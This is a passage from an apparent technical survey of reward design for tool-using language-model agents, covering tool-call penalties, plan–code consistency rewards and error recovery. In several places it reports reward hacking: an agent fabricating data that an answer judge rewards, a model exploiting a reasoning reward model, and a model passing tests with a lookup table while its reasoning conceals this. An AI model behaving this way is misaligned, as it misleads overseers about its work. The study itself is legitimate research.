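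The groups in which every attempt is right may explain this. A larger model can answer more training questions without tools, and on those questions the scaling favours making no calls. If the habit spreads to harder questions, soon no attempt in a group uses a tool, so the group contains no evidence that a tool would have helped. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties early in training can stop a model from exploring tools before it has learned when they are useful.

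*CARE-PO* sets a budget of tool calls for each task before training, based on the task's difficulty, and penalizes calls relative to that budget. The number of calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes (4B, 9B and 27B). On new questions that need several facts, accuracy did not fall significantly for the 4B and 27B models, but it did fall for the 9B model, which cut its calls the most.

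In other experiments, agents made fewer calls and got better results. *AdaTIR* (2026), which also takes difficulty into account, reports 44.4% fewer calls and a gain of 6.6 points on AIME24, or two problems out of 30. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added an efficiency term, modelled on OTC-PO's, to the reward for an agent that checks scientific claims against figures and other evidence. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, responses became half as long, and accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two benchmarks. However, the test prompt encouraged tool use, which may have disadvantaged the agent without the term.

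Better reasoning can also reduce the number of calls. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that reasoned at length before each call made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded, and outperformed agents that called often after little thought. Penalizing calls would not necessarily teach an agent to reason first.

### Paying for tool use

Some models have the opposite problem and don't use tools that would help. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been trained with this tool before, and Qwen3-VL, which had. In the main experiments, they rewarded the models only for correct answers.

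At each stage of training, Ma and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks with and without the tool. They split the difference in accuracy into four parts:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}} = \text{Call Gain} + \text{Schema Gain} - \text{Call Harm} - \text{Schema Harm}$$

Call Gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it. Call Harm is the share it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it. The two schema terms count questions whose result changes when the prompt offers the tool, even though the model doesn't call it.

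Training on the outcome alone mostly made tool calls less harmful. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer without one, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time at the start of training and 4.4% at the end. On questions it could not answer without the tool, calling the tool led to a right answer 9.7% of the time at the start and 13.2% at the end, a change well within the margin of error.

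The trained model still missed chances to use the tool. Ma and colleagues examined 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly without access to the tool, both before and after training. When the tool was available, the model didn't call it and still answered wrongly. They judged that it should have called the tool on 82 of these questions.

To encourage tool calls, the team added 0.1 to the reward of any attempt that both used the tool and gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, whether or not it could already answer the question. Call Gain and Call Harm both rose, and the model became only modestly better at correcting its failures. The bonus changed little for Qwen3-VL.

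Restricting the bonus to correct answers did not prevent this, probably because only the bonus separates the attempts when all of them are correct. GRPO therefore favours calling the tool on easy questions, even though the tool contributed nothing. OTC-PO discourages calls in the same groups. Ma and colleagues suggest rewarding calls that correct a failure and penalising calls that spoil a success. This would require knowing how the model does without the tool, for instance by comparing tool-using and direct answers in the same group.

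### Charging for the wrong tool, and for money

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTIR*, penalise the kind of tool and leave the number of calls alone. They trained a 7B model that could search, run code or answer directly, with the reward

$$R = 0.1\,r_{\text{act}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{out}}$$

On mathematics problems, $r_{\text{act}}$ is 1 if the agent uses code and −1 if it searches at any point. On factual questions, searching gets 1 and using code gets −1. On general instructions, $r_{\text{act}}$ is always 1. $r_{\text{out}}$ scores the answer and is at least 0.1 if the format is correct. A right answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 with code and 0.8 if the agent also searched. A wrong answer with code earns only 0.19, so choosing the proper tool can't make up for a wrong answer. This rule needs only a label for each dataset, whereas ToolRL's partial credit for naming the right tool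 needs a reference call.

Removing the penalty lowered the score on all five benchmarks that the team tested:

| Benchmark | With penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts) | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts) | 44.5% | 42.6% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 62.6% | 58.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.0% | 47.1% |

The largest loss, on MATH500, is 22 problems out of 500. Using one label for a whole dataset is crude, though, because a factual question may need a calculation, such as the number of days between two events. The rule penalises the agent for doing that calculation in Python.

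The penalty also does nothing to limit calls to the approved tool. On AIME25, AutoTIR always picked code, but its tool productivity was lower than ToRL's (6.67 versus 8.57). These scores imply that AutoTIR made about 2.5 calls per problem and ToRL about 1.1. AutoTIR solved five of the 30 problems and ToRL solved three, so the extra runs may have been worth making.

All these rewards count every call equally, although a line of arithmetic takes almost no time or money, while a long simulation or a request to a large commercial model can take a lot of either. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a model to coordinate various tools and other models, with a reward that balances correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences. It presents this as a broader problem than the one OTC-PO addresses by penalizing excessive calls. Preferences matter because the same call may suit a user who wants the best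 possible answer but not one who wants a cheap or quick answer. *CARE-PO* handles part of this by varying the penalty for a call with the level of effort requested, so that a single trained model has both an economical setting and a more capable one.

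## Rewarding agreement between plan, code and evidence

Rewarding an agent for its final answer can also reward it for inventing data. Li, Hu and Wang (2025) show this with an example in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*. A user asks an agent for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent searches for Beijing's weather and finds a range of 16 to 29°C. It never searches for Shanghai's weather, but writes that the city is typically 24 to 32°C, subtracts, and answers. A language model that judges final answers gives the attempt full marks.

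The case raises three separate questions:

- **Plan–code consistency:** does the code carry out the plan? The agent wrote that it first needed Beijing's weather, and its search fetched that.
- **Relevance:** does the output bear on the task? Beijing's temperatures do, but they are only half of what the agent needs.
- **Support:** does the answer follow from the output? It does not, because Shanghai's temperatures came from no tool.

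An attempt can pass on one of these and fail on another, so a reward for one gives little protection on the other two.

### Rewarding complete tool use

Li and colleagues split their agent into a planner, which chooses the tool calls, and a separate summariser model, which writes the answer from what the planner gathered. They train only the planner with reinforcement learning. The planner can call a search engine and a code tool that turns a plain-language instruction into Python and runs it.

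The main part of the planner's reward is tool-use completeness. A judging model reads the attempt $N$ times and each time returns 1 if the calls cover everything the question needs and 0 if one is missing. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i + R_{\text{repeat}} + R_{\text{error}}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the $i$-th verdict and the last two terms are penalties for repeated and incorrect calls. An attempt in the wrong format gets −1. In the weather case the verdict is 0, because the agent still has to look up Shanghai. The judge needs no reference answer, which matters to the team because most questions from real users don't come with one.

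The next table compares training on this reward with training the whole agent on a judge's verdict about its final answer. The first two columns give completeness on the team's own Chinese test questions. The third gives accuracy on 855 questions with known answers from the public benchmark ChineseSimpleQA.

| Model and reward | Completeness, normal | Completeness, hard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
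| 1.7B, final answer | 62.4% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| 1.7B, completeness | 70.2% | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| 8B, final answer | 69.6% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 8B, completeness | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

Accuracy is better evidence than completeness here, because the training rewarded completeness. Accuracy rose by about 6 points, but this gain combines the effects of the new reward and the split into planner and summariser. The split helps even without the new reward, since the planner version was already 2 to 3 points ahead when both kinds of agent learned only by imitation. The choice of algorithm also matters, as the 8B model reached 51.6% with PPO but only 47.4% with GRPO.

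Li and colleagues also labelled 925 attempts by hand as correct or incorrect. The completeness judge agreed with the labels on 74.6% of them and the answer judge on 65.3%. The paper's F1 scores, which combine wrong approvals and wrong rejections, imply that at least 70% of the attempts were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with at least that share of the labels. The scores also imply that the completeness judge correctly rejected only about 40 attempts, while the answer judge correctly rejected about 90. The completeness judge agreed with the labels more often because it rejected fewer good attempts, and these figures are no evidence that it catches more bad ones like the weather case.

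Completeness measures whether the agent made all the calls the task needs, not whether the results support the final answer. A planner can earn full marks for making both searches even if one returns nothing useful and the summariser invents a number. The planner's stated reasons don't affect the reward either, so a vague plan isn't penalised.

### CodeV and judging only the evidence

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer questions about large photographs by writing code to crop them. It examined the correct answers of two earlier agents on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in such photographs. At least one crop showed the object in question for 57% of the correct answers from DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner. For the rest, the agent had cropped the wrong place or nothing at all.

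They trained their own 7B agent, CodeV, with the reward

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ scores the answer, $n$ is the number of times the agent ran code, and $r_t$ scores the output of run $t$. The weight on the answer is the larger of the two. To set $r_t$, a judging model sees the question and the output, such as a cropped image, and decides whether the output gives any useful evidence. A crop that contains one of several relevant objects counts. A huge crop in which the object is barely visible usually doesn't, and obvious misuse of the tool earns a negative score. On questions that need no visual search, $r_t$ stays near zero except for such misuse, so that the agent has no reason to crop for the sake of it.

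The judge does not receive the agent's reasoning or code. Hou and colleagues tried judging both directly and found this brittle and expensive. It is also easier to verify that a crop shows a red umbrella than that a paragraph of reasoning is sound, and checking the crop gives the agent less room to sway the judge through wording.

Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the share of all questions for which the agent gave a correct answer with at least one relevant crop. HRBench-8K uses higher-resolution photographs than HRBench-4K. Thyme is another agent that edits images with code.

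| Agent | V\* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% / 49.7% | 73.1% / 24.7% | 69.1% / 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% / 34.1% | 70.1% / 20.1% | 68.5% / 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% / 7.0% | 76.8% / 1.0% | 71.2% / 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% / 68.0% | 76.1% / 33.5% | 71.3% / 13.3% |

CodeV is about as accurate as the best of the other agents and has relevant evidence far more often. Some of that lead is expected, because the test's judge (GPT-4o) answers nearly the same question that another model answered during training. The other agents were also trained on different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. At the highest resolution, four in five of CodeV's correct answers still came without a relevant crop.

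A cleaner comparison trains the same starting model with different rewards, although it measures only accuracy, not faithfulness. With a reward for the answer alone, the agent averaged 51.2% on reasoning benchmarks and 67.5% on perception benchmarks, and it increasingly answered without code. Adding a consistency reward modelled on Thyme's gave averages of 50.4% and 67.6%. The full CodeV reward gave 54.2% and 69.7%.

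To test whether the agents used their crops, Hou and colleagues masked every image the tool returned, replaced it with noise or a different part of the photograph, or removed it. CodeV responded by changing its next action, for instance by cropping again, in 24% to 51% of cases, compared with 3% to 18% for Pixel-Reasoner and almost none for DeepEyes. But CodeV's final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for DeepEyes and 1% to 4% for Pixel-Reasoner.

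Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on tool outputs. This seems true of its intermediate steps, but its answers seem to depend on those outputs only weakly, since about nine in ten survived the loss of the evidence. The agent can still see the original photograph and often relies on it instead.

CodeV's reward therefore measures whether the tool output is relevant, but not whether it supports the answer. An agent could crop the right object, ignore the crop, answer from its first impression, and still earn the full reward. The judge never reads the agent's plan, so the plan could be vague or fail to match the code.

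*Proof-of-Use* (2025) rewards a search agent for citing the evidence it retrieved. It also alters the evidence to test whether the agent responds to the change, and has a judge score how well the cited evidence supports the answer. A similar method could work for code, since a program's output is easy to alter before the agent reads it.

### ReCode and its gate

CodeV's team avoided judging the reasoning, but Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, made it part of the reward. Their model reads a programming problem, reasons in words, and writes one program, with no chance to run it and try again. The reward is

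$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{outcome}} + [R_{\text{outcome}} = 1] \times R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The format term is 1 or 0. The outcome term is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The bracket is also 1 if the program passes and 0 if it doesn't, so the reasoning score, a number between 0 and 1, counts only for correct programs.

The reasoning score comes from a separate reward model. To train it, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write out the reasoning for a problem, then produce improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher.

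The table shows how the gate changes training for a group of four correctly formatted attempts. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Attempt | Reasoning score | With the gate | Score simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, well reasoned | 0.8 | 2.8 / +1.23 | 2.8 / +1.21 |
| Passes, poorly reasoned | 0.4 | 2.4 / +0.74 | 2.4 / +0.54 |
| Fails, well reasoned | 0.9 | 1.0 / −0.98 | 1.9 / −0.29 |
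| Fails, poorly reasoned | 0.2 | 1.0 / −0.98 | 1.2 / −1.46 |

With the gate, the reasoning score ranks the two correct programs but not the two failed ones. A sound approach that fails because of a missing import gets the same reward as nonsense. If all four programs fail, the model still learns nothing from the group. If all four pass, the reasoning score alone determines the advantages, which Fan and colleagues consider a benefit.

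The benefit depends on how well the reward model can tell good reasoning from bad, which turned out to be hard. On 219 pairs of reasoning that people had checked, the 7B reward model picked the better one 62.6% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. When every program in a group passes, GRPO amplifies the noise in the reward model's scores.

ReCode still did better than training on format and outcome alone. The 7B model's average over nine scores from four families of programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training with the outcome reward and 58.5% after training with ReCode. The LiveCodeBench percentages imply a test of 166 problems, of which the model solved 46 with ReCode and 39 with the outcome reward. Its responses on that benchmark were also 23% shorter with ReCode, so the gain didn't come from longer reasoning.

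Fan and colleagues then removed the gate in two ways and tracked the first 500 training steps on LiveCodeBench. One version added the reasoning score for every program, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests the program passed. Both did worse than the gated reward, and addition did worst. Under addition, the reasoning score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the programs stopped improving, a sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge. With the gate, the score rose slowly and the programs kept improving.

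The gate doesn't distinguish between failed programs, so it combines naturally with a reward that grades failures. Fan and colleagues tried one that gives 1 for passing, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for code that doesn't compile. After 400 steps, the model trained with this reward alone solved 40 of the LiveCodeBench problems, the model trained with ReCode alone solved 42, and the model trained with both solved 45. This order is expected, but differences of two or three problems could be due to chance.

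The method's full name, Consistency-Gated GRPO, is a little misleading because the reward model is given the problem and the reasoning but not the program. If a polished plan describes sorting a list and the program passes by doing something quite different, the attempt still earns the full reasoning score. ReCode therefore measures the quality of the plan and the correctness of the result, but none of the three links. A vague plan should still score poorly, since the reward model was trained to mark down gaps in the logic.

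Fan and colleagues sampled 44,000 solutions from a 32B model and asked GPT-4o-mini whether each program matched its reasoning. About a quarter did not, and the team dropped them from the analysis. Among the rest, 27.2% of programs with flawless reasoning passed the tests, compared with 23.3% of those with flawed reasoning. Good reasoning was only weakly linked to correct code, and most of the programs that passed had flawed reasoning.

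### Scoring a plan by the code written from it

Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, avoid judging the plan's wording at all. One model, the planner, writes a plan that sets out the inputs and outputs, the steps, the branches and the loops. A second model, the coder, writes $M$ programs from it. The plan's accuracy reward is

$$r_{\text{plan}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma(p_j)$$

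where $p_j$ is the share of tests that program $j$ passes and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that gives extra weight to programs that pass more tests. A second term favours plans that lead to faster algorithms. The coder stays fixed while the planner trains. Afterwards the planner stays fixed and the coder trains, with a reward for passing tests and a bonus for using little memory if it passes them all.

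The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt by a 7B model.

| Training | LiveBench | MBPP | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder, neither trained | 33.9% | 68.5% | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| Only the coder trained | 35.3% | 71.3% | 25.4% | 10.2% |
| Only the planner trained | 36.7% | 72.9% | 26.7% | 9.7% |
| Both trained | 37.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 11.7% |
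| One model, ordinary GRPO | 34.5% | 73.4% | 24.5% | 9.1% |

The comparison with ordinary GRPO is uneven because CoRe-Code trains two models and uses both to answer each question. Training only the planner gives a more informative comparison, since the coder is then the same as in the untrained pair. The gains of 0.8 to 4.4 points must therefore come from the plans, which the coder evidently used to some extent.

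This is an indirect measure of plan–code consistency. If better plans lead to better programs, the programs depend on the plans, but they don't necessarily follow them. Dou and colleagues describe the coder as rewarded for translating plans faithfully, but its reward is based only on test results and memory use. A coder that ignores a bad plan and solves the problem another way therefore gets a higher reward than one that follows the plan.

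The planner can also take shortcuts to earn reward. It can write a plan so detailed that it is nearly the finished program, which leaves the coder little to decide. Or it can keep the plan vague. Suppose the coder solves a problem 60% of the time without help. An empty plan leaves that rate unchanged, while a specific plan with one mistake might cut it to 40%, so the empty plan gets the higher reward.

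Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, added a term that pays nothing for an empty plan. Their method, TraceLift, also has a fixed model write the program, and its reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{tests}} + 0.5\,Q\,(p - p_0)$$

where $Q$ is a reward model's score for the quality of the plan, $p$ is how often the fixed model succeeds with the plan, and $p_0$ is how often it succeeds without one. If the success rate is 60% either way, the second term is zero however well written the plan is. If a plan with a quality score of 0.8 raises the rate to 90%, the term adds 0.12.

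The multiplication by $Q$ is essential because all plans for one problem share the same $p_0$, which GRPO would otherwise cancel. As a side effect, a higher quality score increases the penalty when a plan lowers the success rate, so among harmful plans, badly written ones receive higher rewards. For a plan that takes the rate from 60% to 40%, the penalty is 0.09 if its quality score is 0.9 and only 0.03 if the score is 0.3.

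TraceLift raised average accuracy on four programming benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.0 for Llama3.1-8B and 2.4 for Qwen3-4B, compared with rewarding test results alone. These gains are averaged over three runs. Like CoRe-Code, TraceLift measures whether a plan helps, so a planner that writes most of the program into the plan would still do well.

### Comparing code with its description

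A check of code against words can be a simple rule if the words have a fixed structure. In Tam, Lin and colleagues' (2026) *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, a model learns to write its own tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a description in JSON that lists the function's name, its parameters and their types. A judging model gives the tool an overall quality score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the judge reward is

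$$r_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if the code has a syntax error} \\ 0.5\,s & \text{if code and description disagree} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tool's description and its function disagree when their signatures (the function's name and parameters) differ. For example, if the description of a currency tool lists a parameter called `date` but the function expects `day`, the tool's score is halved. A separate term adds 0.5 when the signatures match. The score also includes the fraction of 16 hidden questions that a recent copy of the model answers correctly by calling the tool.

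The rule cannot detect a difference between a function's described and actual behaviour. If a function is described as giving exchange rates for any date, but it accepts a date and always returns today's rate, the signatures match and the rule deducts nothing. The hidden questions are more likely to expose that fault. The agent can also satisfy the rule by working out the function first and copying its parameters into the description, which is harmless here because the description is supposed to fit the code.

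A 4B model trained this way averaged 79.9% on ten kinds of reasoning task it had not trained on, compared with 76.5% for the best method that wrote tools without such training. In a separate comparison, removing the judge reward lowered the average on these tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%. This removed the quality score and the penalty for syntax errors as well as the halving, so the signature check's contribution can't be separated from theirs.

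*ARCHER* (2026) applies a similar rule to calculator calls. When a reference solution uses the calculator, an attempt earns 0.2 for calling it, 0.2 for pairing its calls with results, and 0.6 if those results are consistent with what the calculator computes. This guards against made-up outputs, which any check of whether results support a conclusion has to rule out first. It doesn't stop an agent from calculating something irrelevant.

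### Direct rewards for plan–code consistency

Directly rewarding an agent for writing code that carries out its plan remains almost untested. None of these experiments compares training with and without such a reward. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether programs implemented the stated reasoning, but they used the verdicts to clean a benchmark, not to train the model.

The gap between plan and code is certainly wide enough to be worth studying. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, had four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, write C++ functions from software requirements and explain each one in a few steps. In at least half of the functions whose explanation mentioned a check, such as a test for empty input, a keyword search found no check in the code. (The search is crude. It can miss an unusual check, and it accepts any check, including the wrong one.)

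When Mahmud and colleagues asked for secure code, the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats and prevention rose from 7.1% to 18.1%. The share of functions with a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%, but the code compiled no more reliably, and more than a quarter of the functions were still stubs. The experiment changed the prompt, not the reward, but it suggests that a model can change what it writes about its code more easily than the code itself.

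A consistency reward would have to account for plans that match the code without helping to solve the task. In the digit-sum task, an agent could write "use Python to work out the answer", a plan that almost any program would match. It could also plan to count the digits, as the clean miss did, and write code that counts them. The plan and code would agree, but the answer would be wrong. For an agent that works over several turns, it would be even easier to rewrite the plan after each run to describe the code it already has.

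ReCode's gate would withhold the reward from the wrong answer, and TraceLift's comparison against having no plan would withhold it from the vague plan. An obvious experiment is to combine the two with a consistency check, but that would need a judge that reads both plan and code, and CodeV found such judges brittle and expensive.

Even a successful consistency reward might not make agents more accurate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a 4B model that learned to pass visible tests with a lookup table of expected outputs, while describing only generic debugging in its reasoning. Three changes to the training made the model's reasoning match its code better, because it mentioned the table more often. A person reading the reasoning was then more likely to notice the shortcut, but the model didn't necessarily stop using it.

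## Recovery learned from a reward for the final result alone

An agent can learn to repair failed code even when its reward depends only on the final result. It is more likely to reach a right answer if it fixes the error than if it gives up, so training favours repair on average. But *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that even a retry that runs without error gets a negative advantage if the attempt ends in a wrong answer.

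### Self-correction in ReTool

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B Qwen2.5 model to solve competition mathematics problems with Python. The model first imitated solutions in which code and its output replaced calculations done by hand. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They gave no reward for code that ran, to reduce reward hacking and leave the model free to try different approaches. When code failed, the model received the error message.

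After 400 training steps, ReTool's model averaged 67.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.9% for imitation alone and 40.0% for reinforcement learning without Python after 1,080 steps. By the end, nearly 98% of its responses contained code, and the average number of lines had grown almost fivefold. ToRL suggests that its penalty may have led to overly simple code, whereas ReTool had no penalty and its code grew longer.

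In one example, the model repaired code that had failed. The problem involves coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents, and asks for how many amounts up to 1,000 cents one uses the fewest possible coins by always picking the largest coin that fits. The model's code called a function named `greedy` that it had not defined in that block, and Python returned a `NameError`. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", put the missing definitions into one block, and ran it successfully.

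Feng and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and note that the training examples did not explicitly teach code self-correction. But a single example can't show that reinforcement learning taught it. The conference version, *ReTool* (2026), adds a count of words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed block of code and the next one. These words peaked early in training and then became less frequent. The team attributes the decline to the model writing correct code the first time more often. That is plausible, but the count would also fall if the model still repaired its code without writing such words.

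The ReTool team also checked whether the last block of code in each response ran. In correct responses, it nearly always did. For the 7B model that Bai and colleagues studied, by contrast, the last run had failed in about a third of correct responses. In ReTool's wrong responses, the share of final blocks that ran fell during training. This doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse at repairs, because a better model gets only the harder problems wrong.

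The same difficulty affects a result from Wang and colleagues, who found that success on attempts with errors fell after outcome-only training in one ReTool setting. A fairer test would give both models the same error to recover from.

### Comparing two models in the same state

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the outcome alone and compared it with the base model. They used two tasks in which a program can score individual steps. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the unit test results, and can revise the program for up to ten turns. In FrozenLake, a simple game, the agent has up to 70 moves to cross a grid to a goal.

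The comparison had three steps:

1. Collect states from the middle of attempts, half from each model's attempts. A state includes the full history up to that point.
2. Sample 16 possible next actions from each model in every state.
3. Score the actions and compare the two averages. In DeepCoder-MT, the score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. In FrozenLake, it is the exact $Q^*$, the value of a move if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

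Zhu and colleagues then repeated this in states just after an error. For DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the current program, and kept the result if it passed fewer tests. For FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the result if it took the agent further from the goal. They also had both models continue from these error states to see how often each finished the task.

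| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Error states where the trained model chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks finished from error states, base model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks finished from error states, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Training did not improve the model's next action in ordinary states, where average quality fell slightly. After an error, the trained model chose a better action than it had before training about two thirds of the time. Its higher finishing rates are weaker evidence that it learned to recover, because it may finish more tasks from any starting point, and the team did not report finishing rates from ordinary states. But a general improvement would not explain why its individual actions were better only after errors.

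Both measures of step quality are stricter than the training reward. In FrozenLake, $Q^*$ shrinks by 5% for every extra move, so a wrong step and the step back lower it by about 10%. The training reward stays the same as long as the agent reaches the goal within 70 moves. In DeepCoder-MT, a rough first program scores badly even if its test results help the agent write a correct one. Some of the agent's apparent weakness in ordinary states may therefore come from extra turns that training never discouraged.

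The injected errors also differ from most execution failures. A program that passes fewer tests can still run without an error message, and a move away from the goal is still legal. The agent did not make these errors itself, and its own mistakes could be harder to fix if they come from a misunderstanding it still has. Zhu and colleagues describe both kinds of error state as proxies.

Their test on BFCL, the tool-call benchmark, comes closer to ordinary execution failures. They took 191 partial attempts that contained a tool-call error, 100 from the base model and 91 from the trained one, and let each model take one further action. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases (about 79) and the base model in 27.2% (about 52). In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the function did not support. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trained model still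 failed to correct most of the calls at its next step.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly makes the model more reliable at combining reasonable actions into a long attempt. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the base model assigned the trained model's actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But the trained model's whole successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model than under the base model. However, only the measurement for whole attempts includes the model's reasoning text, so much of the difference could lie in how the trained model reasons.

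### What happens with fewer turns

An agent that relies on correcting errors needs enough turns to do so. Zhu and colleagues told the models how many turns they had and measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Each cell in the table gives this rate with a quarter of the usual turns, then with all of them. The last column shows BudgetMix, their own remedy.

| Task and model | Base | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
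|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | 34.0% / 48.3% | 29.2% / 59.0% | 38.1% / 61.2% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | 42.8% / 56.8% | 31.5% / 66.5% | 45.5% / 66.8% |
| FrozenLake, 4B | 30.3% / 61.6% | 28.7% / 72.4% | 37.6% / 73.5% |
| FrozenLake, 8B | 34.0% / 58.5% | 31.9% / 78.0% | 40.8% / 79.6% |
| BFCL, 4B | 3.0% / 26.4% | 2.5% / 30.2% | 8.5% / 30.8% |
| BFCL, 8B | 4.8% / 37.8% | 3.8% / 45.0% | 10.5% / 47.2% |
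| InterCode-SQL (databases), 4B | 23.1% / 33.5% | 23.1% / 46.0% | 28.9% / 47.5% |
| InterCode-SQL (databases), 8B | 29.8% / 40.8% | 27.0% / 49.4% | 33.1% / 50.4% |

The GRPO model beat the base model in all eight rows, both with the usual number of turns and with half as many. With a quarter of the usual turns, it did worse than the base model in seven rows and the same in one. Most of these gaps were small, but the 8B GRPO model scored 11 points below its base model on DeepCoder-MT. The tasks are still possible with so few turns, since an agent can in principle submit a correct program on its first turn.

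On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097. The team measured the step scores on 512 fixed states from the base model's attempts, so part of the fall may come from testing the trained model on histories unlike those it now produces.

Zhu and colleagues warn that this trade-off is risky when an agent cannot undo its actions, such as financial transactions or database changes. An agent trained where every mistake can be corrected has little incentive to avoid mistakes on its first attempt.

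### Exact step rewards, GiGPO and BudgetMix

One remedy is to reward good steps. In FrozenLake, where the exact $Q^*$ values were available, using them as a process reward made performance much steadier when moves were short, but few real tasks offer such values.

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) tries to extract step-level credit from the final results. It looks for states that several attempts at the same task have in common and compares how well the attempts did from there. It then adds this step advantage to the usual one for the whole attempt:

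$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{attempt}} + A_{i,t}^{\text{step}}$$

GiGPO's step advantage compares actions taken from the same state, so it works when states recur across attempts. Attempts at the same FrozenLake map often pass through the same squares, and with a quarter of the usual moves, the 4B model scored 38.4% with GiGPO and 28.7% with GRPO. In DeepCoder-MT, two attempts rarely reach the same state, so there are few actions to compare. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO scored 28.8% there, about the same as GRPO. With the 8B model and the full number of turns, GiGPO scored lower than GRPO on both tasks, by 6.5 points on FrozenLake and 7.8 on DeepCoder-MT.

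The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate each action from 0 to 10 and used the ratings as a process reward. Even this strong judge's ratings were not consistently good guidance, particularly on BFCL.

BudgetMix leaves the reward alone and varies the number of turns during training. For each group of attempts at a task, it draws a limit $T$ at random from ten values between a tenth of the full number of turns and all of them:

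$$T \sim \text{Uniform}\left\{\left\lceil \tfrac{k}{10}\,T_{\max} \right\rceil : k = 1, \dots, 10\right\}$$

The prompt states the limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns earns 0. Suppose one attempt at a coding task succeeds on its first turn, another on its second after a repair, a third on its fourth, and a fourth never does. If the attempts went the same way under every limit, the advantages would be:

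| Attempt | Limit of 10 turns | Limit of 2 turns | Limit of 1 turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on turn 1 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Succeeds on turn 2 | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Succeeds on turn 4 | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Never succeeds | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Over many groups of attempts, early success receives the most reward, but repairing a failed run doesn't lower the reward when there is time for it. OTC-PO, by contrast, gives correct attempts more reward for using fewer tool calls, however much time they had.

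Zhu and colleagues combined BudgetMix with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO. Averaged over the three algorithms, four tasks and two model sizes, BudgetMix raised success by 7.5 points when the agent was allowed a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and 1.3 with all of them. Step quality stayed level or rose slightly during training. Some of the gain probably comes from practice with the test conditions, since the models trained without BudgetMix had never trained with a short limit. The method also relies on telling the agent its turn limit, which a user may not know in advance.

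### Repairing a call and changing tool

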